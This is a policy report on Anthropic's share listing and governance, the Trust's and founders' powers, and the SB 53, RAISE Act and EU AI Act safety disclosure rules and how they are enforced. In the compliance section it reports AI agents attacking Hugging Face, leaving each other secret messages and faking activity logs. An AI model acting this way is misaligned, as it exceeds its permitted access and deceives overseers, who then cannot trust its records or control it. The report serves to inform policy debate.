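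Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership supports that. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security. In October 2026 the fifth seat was empty. None of the four trustees is known for research on making AI safe, though they are able people with little reason to fear Anthropic's managers, and Stubbs can surely follow a technical argument. Paul Christiano, who is known for safety research, was one of the first trustees, but he left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

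The board has a committee on safety and risk. At the time of the filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run or overseen large organisations, but they would depend on Anthropic's staff to explain a model's test results. It is unclear whether this committee could halt a release, as OpenAI's can.

Anthropic also uses an exemption for companies in which one holder controls the election of directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose board candidates, but Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that does this. Amodei, a co-founder, therefore has a say in finding the people who will oversee her and the other founders, although the Trust makes the final choice for its own seats.

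In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who could say no if profit conflicted with the company's mission, and compares Anthropic with OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's staff reversed Sam Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of that power. If directors chosen by the Trust dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders and employees could vote to overrule the Trust without having to resign.

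This makes a chaotic week less likely, but it also lets the people whom the Trust oversees remove it. The Trust is a strong check on outside shareholders and a much weaker one on the founders acting with their staff. How worrying this is depends on what the staff want. Their savings are largely in Anthropic shares, which gives them a reason to oppose an expensive delay. But a $2 billion charge for matching donations suggests that many employees are giving away a good part of their wealth, and some joined because they were worried about AI, so they might side with the Trust.

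### What Anthropic told investors about safety

The S-1 is unusual for a document meant to sell shares. Anthropic tells buyers on the first page that it is a public benefit corporation, and it warns them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz also found passages where the company says it does not try to earn as much as it could.

Mowshowitz was nevertheless disappointed. In his reading, Anthropic mentions the risk of extinction only briefly, treats controlling AI as a fairly ordinary problem, and plays down how much it would give up for safety. It supports slowing AI development but presents this as something for the whole industry to do, apart from measures such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company. It also tells investors that it expects to use AI to improve its own AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't. An investor could reasonably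 conclude that Anthropic would keep pace with its rivals unless everyone slowed down.

Five weeks after the first filing, Anthropic announced that it would delay training for six weeks, alone. Anthropic therefore seems to have understated in its S-1 what it was willing to do, at least on a small scale. Companies selling shares have good reason to sound predictable, and a prospectus is probably a poor guide to how managers will behave in a crisis, since they may do more or less than it suggests.

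As the sale approached, Anthropic warned in its November amendment that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", meaning that AI is greatly speeding up AI research. Rijo explains that reaching it could trigger extra safety rules. Although the filing was written for investors, it also gave the public important information.

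### What securities law makes of the warnings

American securities law requires a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares. If the registration statement contains an important falsehood, or leaves out something that investors needed to know, people who bought the shares can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that managed the sale can be liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care.

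Detailed warnings protect a company against such claims. If Anthropic holds back a profitable model and its shares fall, it can answer that it warned buyers this might happen. In 1995 Congress gave companies extra protection for forecasts but excluded initial public offerings, so a company writing an S-1 has a particular reason to be thorough. A long list of serious risks is therefore weak evidence that managers are worried, since lawyers would include many of them anyway.

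A risk warning can mislead investors if what it describes as possible has already happened. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, when it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this in 2023. The Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. The risk of such lawsuits encourages updates like Anthropic's new sentence about AI-driven research. "May imminently" would have been hard to defend if the company had already passed its threshold.

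The same reasoning could apply to the November delay, if Anthropic had decided on it before the shares went on sale and a court considered it important to investors. But damages under section 11 depend on how far the shares have fallen below the price the buyer paid, capped at the offering price. In early December Anthropic's shares were 45% above the offering price, so a buyer who still held them had nothing to recover.

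Securities law protects investors' money but does not require Anthropic to reduce any of the risks. A company could in principle comply with it by publishing an entirely accurate account of a reckless plan. Someone harmed by Claude cannot sue on the ground that the S-1 described the danger badly.

The listing did make another kind of lawsuit easier to bring. Delaware lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its interests if they hold 2% of its shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% is $30 billion, so only a handful of investors could have qualified alone before the listing. Now anyone with about 24,000 shares at the offering price can sue, including a charity that thinks Anthropic is moving too fast or an investor who thinks it is too cautious. Such a suit would be hard to win, because the law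 gives directors so much freedom in how they balance those interests, but it could bring internal documents to light.

### The lesson of Ben & Jerry's

Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who doubts that OpenAI's arrangement will last, and his co-author Reiter argue that directors who override investors can defeat their own mission. Their example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to run the business while an independent board protected the brand's social mission. Unilever could not replace that board at will.

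In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel. Several American states responded by selling their Unilever investments or barring new ones. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli part of the business to its local licensee, which kept selling in the territories. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, failed to get an emergency order against the sale, and settled. It sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of suppressing its statements about Gaza. After Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a new company in 2025, the brand introduced term limits that made the board's long-serving chair ineligible.

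The board had a legal right to defend the mission, but Unilever had the money and the assets, and it bypassed the board. The ice cream stayed on sale where the board had wanted to withdraw it, and the board lost influence. Investors who watch such a dispute may also refuse to fund the next company with a similar board, or demand a way out before they invest.

The comparison is limited because Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's and ran its operations, so it could sell part of the business without the independent board's approval. Anthropic's ownership is spread among many shareholders, and its board controls both the operations and the mission. The Ben & Jerry's board also campaigned outspokenly for about twenty years before the worst of the conflict, so the arrangement was not a complete failure. OpenAI's experience in 2023 is a closer parallel because its staff and compute supplier could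 have carried on without the board.

Even so, the danger to Anthropic is real. If its directors withheld every new model for two years and customers left for competitors, the company would still have to pay for the computing capacity it had contracted for. It might then have to give up capacity, borrow on bad terms or sell itself to a partner that cared less about safety. A short delay carries little risk of this while the company has $200 billion, but a very long one could give the technology to the people the directors trusted least.

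Fried and Reiter conclude that investors' power to end the Trust makes Anthropic's arrangement workable. They argue that trustees who know investors can remove them will avoid ruinous decisions, and that investors with a way out will be more willing to provide money. This was a reasonable account of the failsafe Anthropic described in 2023, which let a supermajority of shareholders end the Trust. It fits the final share structure less well, because the investors who provided most of the money can no longer end the Trust without the founders.

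The argument still partly holds, because the founders and employees also own shares and would lose a lot if the trustees ruined the company. They can still act as the safety valve that Fried and Reiter want. But their interests differ from those of an investor who bought at $83. The founders have promised to give away most of their shares, care about their reputations and may value the mission for its own sake. They might tolerate losses that ordinary shareholders would not, or protect their own positions when ordinary shareholders would prefer new managers.

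The very high demand for the shares also counts against the claim that investors need a way to end the Trust, since buyers paid more than the planned price for shares without that power. They may have relied on being able to sell at any time, which investors in private companies usually cannot do, or they may not have expected the Trust to cost them much. The argument remains unsettled because the structure has not yet faced a decision that would cost shareholders a large part of their money.

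### How going public changes companies

The effect of a stock market listing on a company is hard to measure because companies choose when to list. They often list after a breakthrough, and their research might have become less original afterwards even without a listing. To address this problem, Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) looks at American companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003, and compares those that completed it with those that withdrew and stayed private.

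Companies that withdraw their IPOs may be weaker than those that list, so Bernstein also used the Nasdaq's movement in the two months after each filing. More companies cancel their IPOs when the market falls, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their research. Differences linked to these market movements are therefore more likely to be effects of the listing.

Companies that went public produced about as many patents as those that stayed private, but other inventors cited their new patents roughly 40% less, a sign that the work had become less original. Many of their best inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from outside. Bernstein found a smaller decline where managers were harder to remove, which suggests that fear of shareholders was part of the cause.

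Anthropic's founders are about as hard to remove as managers can be, so this evidence suggests they should feel less of that pressure than most managers. But their control does not keep researchers from leaving once those researchers can sell their shares. Anthropic has just moved more than a hundred people into safety work, and losing experienced staff might do it more harm than any shareholder vote. The study measures patents, though, and provides little direct evidence about whether a company tests its products carefully.

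Founder control does not seem to have put investors off at other companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares outperformed similar companies by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. The most sought-after companies are the ones that can demand founder control, so these figures do not prove that it improves results. Most of those founders also wanted their companies to earn as much as possible, while Anthropic's have told investors that they sometimes will not pursue that goal.

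## Laws that require safety disclosure whatever investors want

Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation can choose to resist investors, but three laws impose some safety duties on the labs whatever their owners prefer: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. The American laws mostly require labs to publish their safety rules and follow them. The European law also requires them to reduce the risks, and it is the only one with fines large enough to worry a leading lab.

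### What the three laws require

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property, not counting falls in share prices. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

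New York began with a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature replaced much of it with California's text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states now require identical frameworks and model reports. New York also requires registration and has a regulator that can write further rules.

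The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and mitigate the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties.

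| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | European Commission |
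| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, gives the New York deadline, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the fines. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not these duties. Models on the European market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

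SB 53 forbids labs from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. But it covers only staff whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical incidents. Other employees still have California's general protection for reporting illegal conduct. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed SB 53's protection. The California Legislature's analysis lists the removal of contractors among those amendments. New York's RAISE Act seems to have no whistleblower section, so staff there rely on the state's labour law, which covers contractors. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, former staff and shareholders, though it is unclear how much it would help staff in San Francisco.

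### A launch before a share sale

Suppose a lab plans to sell shares on a Friday in February 2027 and wants to launch its best model on the Monday before. It has finished testing whether the model helps with cyberattacks, but it needs three more weeks to finish testing whether the model helps with biological weapons.

SB 53 does not itself forbid this launch. Launching breaks the law if the lab's framework promises to finish the biology tests before any release, but is probably legal if the framework only commits managers to review the available evidence. In both cases, the lab must publish a summary of its assessments and their results by the day of the launch, and must not mislead the public about them. It could not write that the model had passed the biology tests unless it reasonably believed so. The lab still chooses the tests, sets the pass mark and makes the final decision.

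The lab might also weaken its framework first. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the public might learn of the change only after the share sale. A court could decide that the old version binds the lab until it publishes the new one, but this seems to be untested.

New York would treat the launch in nearly the same way, unless its regulator writes stricter rules. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the lab would have had to consider whether the launch was safe enough, whatever it had promised in its framework. Later amendments removed the ban.

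In Europe, the lab must assess and mitigate systemic risk regardless of its own policy, so launching without the biology results would probably breach that duty. The lab doesn't need permission to launch, but under the code it should send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by launch, though it may send an interim version and complete it within 15 working days. The Commission can later demand documents, test the model itself and order the lab to restrict or withdraw it. The lab could postpone these obligations by launching in Europe a month after the American launch, and the share sale could go ahead based on the American launch alone.

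None of the three laws makes it an offence to hurry to please investors. Securities law would require the prospectus to describe the tests accurately if they mattered to buyers, and OpenAI's directors have agreed with the attorneys general not to consider shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. But before Friday, a regulator would most likely hear about the missing tests from an employee.

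### Fines compared with revenue

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16,956 million, or about $1.3 billion a week. At that rate, the company takes about eight minutes to bring in $1 million, California's maximum fine, and about 23 minutes to bring in the amount of New York's fine for a repeat violation. OpenAI, which had $10 billion in revenue that quarter, takes about 13 minutes to bring in $1 million.

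The maximum fine in Europe is far higher and depends on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter matched the third. The Commission could then fine it up to $1.5 billion, a little more than a week's revenue.

The gains from an early launch are a better comparison for the American fine. If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, as in the earlier estimate of what its delays cost, launching three weeks early would bring in about $390 million. A 1% higher price in a share sale as large as Anthropic's would be worth over $900 million. A lab that cared only about money would accept the fine without much thought, even if a court counted dozens of violations. It would worry more about customers and future investors learning that it had broken its own safety rules.

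### Compliance so far

The most serious test of SB 53 so far is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law may not have applied. The law lists four kinds of critical incident, and three require physical injury or enormous damage. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet. They also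 noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deception, so the case for a compulsory report is stronger now than when Snow spoke. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because its law defines a critical incident in the same words.

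OpenAI may also have broken its own framework. The framework it published in May, as SB 53 requires, promises to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. If the group is right, this is the kind of violation SB 53 handles best, because anyone can compare the promise with the published reports.

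No fine under SB 53 seems to have been made public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI uses older and broader laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. If that is true, the state has struggled to get details even with the legal power to demand them.

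Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so private groups have also had to use other laws. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents acted without human control.

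New York is still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the state's Attorney General announced an enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The European Commission does not seem to have fined anyone under the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

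### Federal attempts to override the states

In late 2025, Congress considered using a defence bill to block state AI laws. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed the proposal, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The final bill left the proposal out. President Trump then signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

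A newer draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It could suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California's lawsuit might survive, because unfair competition law applies to every business.

### Cost, conflict and slower progress

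Industry opponents say these laws are costly, differ between states and could slow useful research. The cost objection is weak for the companies covered. Employing 50 people for this work at $1 million each would cost a lab less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. SB 53 also accepts the safety reports that labs already publish with their models, and its revenue threshold spares small companies most of the work.

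Conflicting state rules are a more reasonable worry, but New York largely removed the conflict by copying California's law. A lab can meet both states' incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Ro Khanna, one of eight members of Congress who opposed California's earlier safety bill, SB 1047, told Mission Local that he still prefers federal regulation. Federal regulation would be simpler, but Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law.

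None of the American laws yet requires a lab to slow down. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This may be partly self-interest, since large labs can afford compliance more easily than newcomers. But a rule that binds every competitor also addresses the labs' most common reason for relaxing their own promises, which is that others will not wait.

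### Companies that write their own rules

The critics' main objection is harder to answer. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said of the labs in Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Because a lab risks a fine for breaking a precise promise but not a vague one, SB 53 gives lawyers a reason to remove the commitments that would be most useful in the February launch.

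The labs can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document the law requires. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work, but published a separate framework for regulators. Anthropic also has a compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. It removed its promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect. SB 53 does not make every voluntary promise a legal duty, though it forbids misleading statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

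*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the approach as a way to gather evidence before governments know enough to write detailed rules. It accepts that California needs better outside evaluation and more information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, so the group knows both sides well but is not entirely independent of either. The argument is convincing for the first years of a law, but it becomes weaker if the law fails to collect the evidence, as happened with the Hugging Face attack.

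### Outside audits, evaluators inside labs and licences

SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An early draft of SB 53 also included audits and allowed extra time for an auditing industry to develop, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Legislators dropped the audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

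METR and Redwood learned a great deal about the agents' behaviour, but the scope of their inquiry depended on OpenAI's permission. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. A compulsory audit could cover those subjects. However, an auditor that the lab chose and paid would still have a reason to be lenient, and a yearly audit would find the February violation months after the shares were sold.

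California's Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, addresses part of this problem. The state would assign the evaluators, and the Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release. The evaluators would be most useful inside the lab, where they would know before the launch if a test was unfinished. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and rotates them because people who work beside a company's staff for years may start to share their outlook. Evaluators inside an AI lab would also see trade secrets, and would need strict limits on their shareholdings and later jobs.

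A second bill, SB 27, would make labs publish monthly figures on how they divide their compute among risk reduction, research and serving customers. The figures would show if a lab moved compute from safety work to serving customers before a share offering. The state could also limit how much compute labs use for frontier research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports both bills but would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

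Arnold and Llerena suggest an easier change, having labs report at regular intervals as well as at launches. They cite METR's argument that tying reports to launches encourages companies to rush the tests. Regular reports would also cover models that a lab uses internally for months before selling them. The reports would need minimum testing standards, or a lab could avoid reporting bad results by not looking for them.

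Licensing would go furthest, because a lab would need a regulator's approval before it released a model, or even before it trained one, much as a drug company needs FDA approval before it sells a drug. Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023. Under licensing, the February launch would wait until the regulator approved the model, whatever the date of the share sale, whereas under AB 1 it would go ahead unless the state acted in time.

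The objections to licensing are also stronger. The FDA can check whether a drug helped patients in a trial, but researchers still disagree about which tests would show that a general model is safe. A slow or cautious regulator could delay useful medical tools, and established labs might influence the standards to keep out competitors. A state licence would not stop a lab from launching elsewhere. New York's office hired its first full-time employee only in September, so it could hardly review every frontier model soon. State-assigned evaluators with the power to recommend a suspension seem a more practical next step, and their work could help establish the standards that a licence would need.
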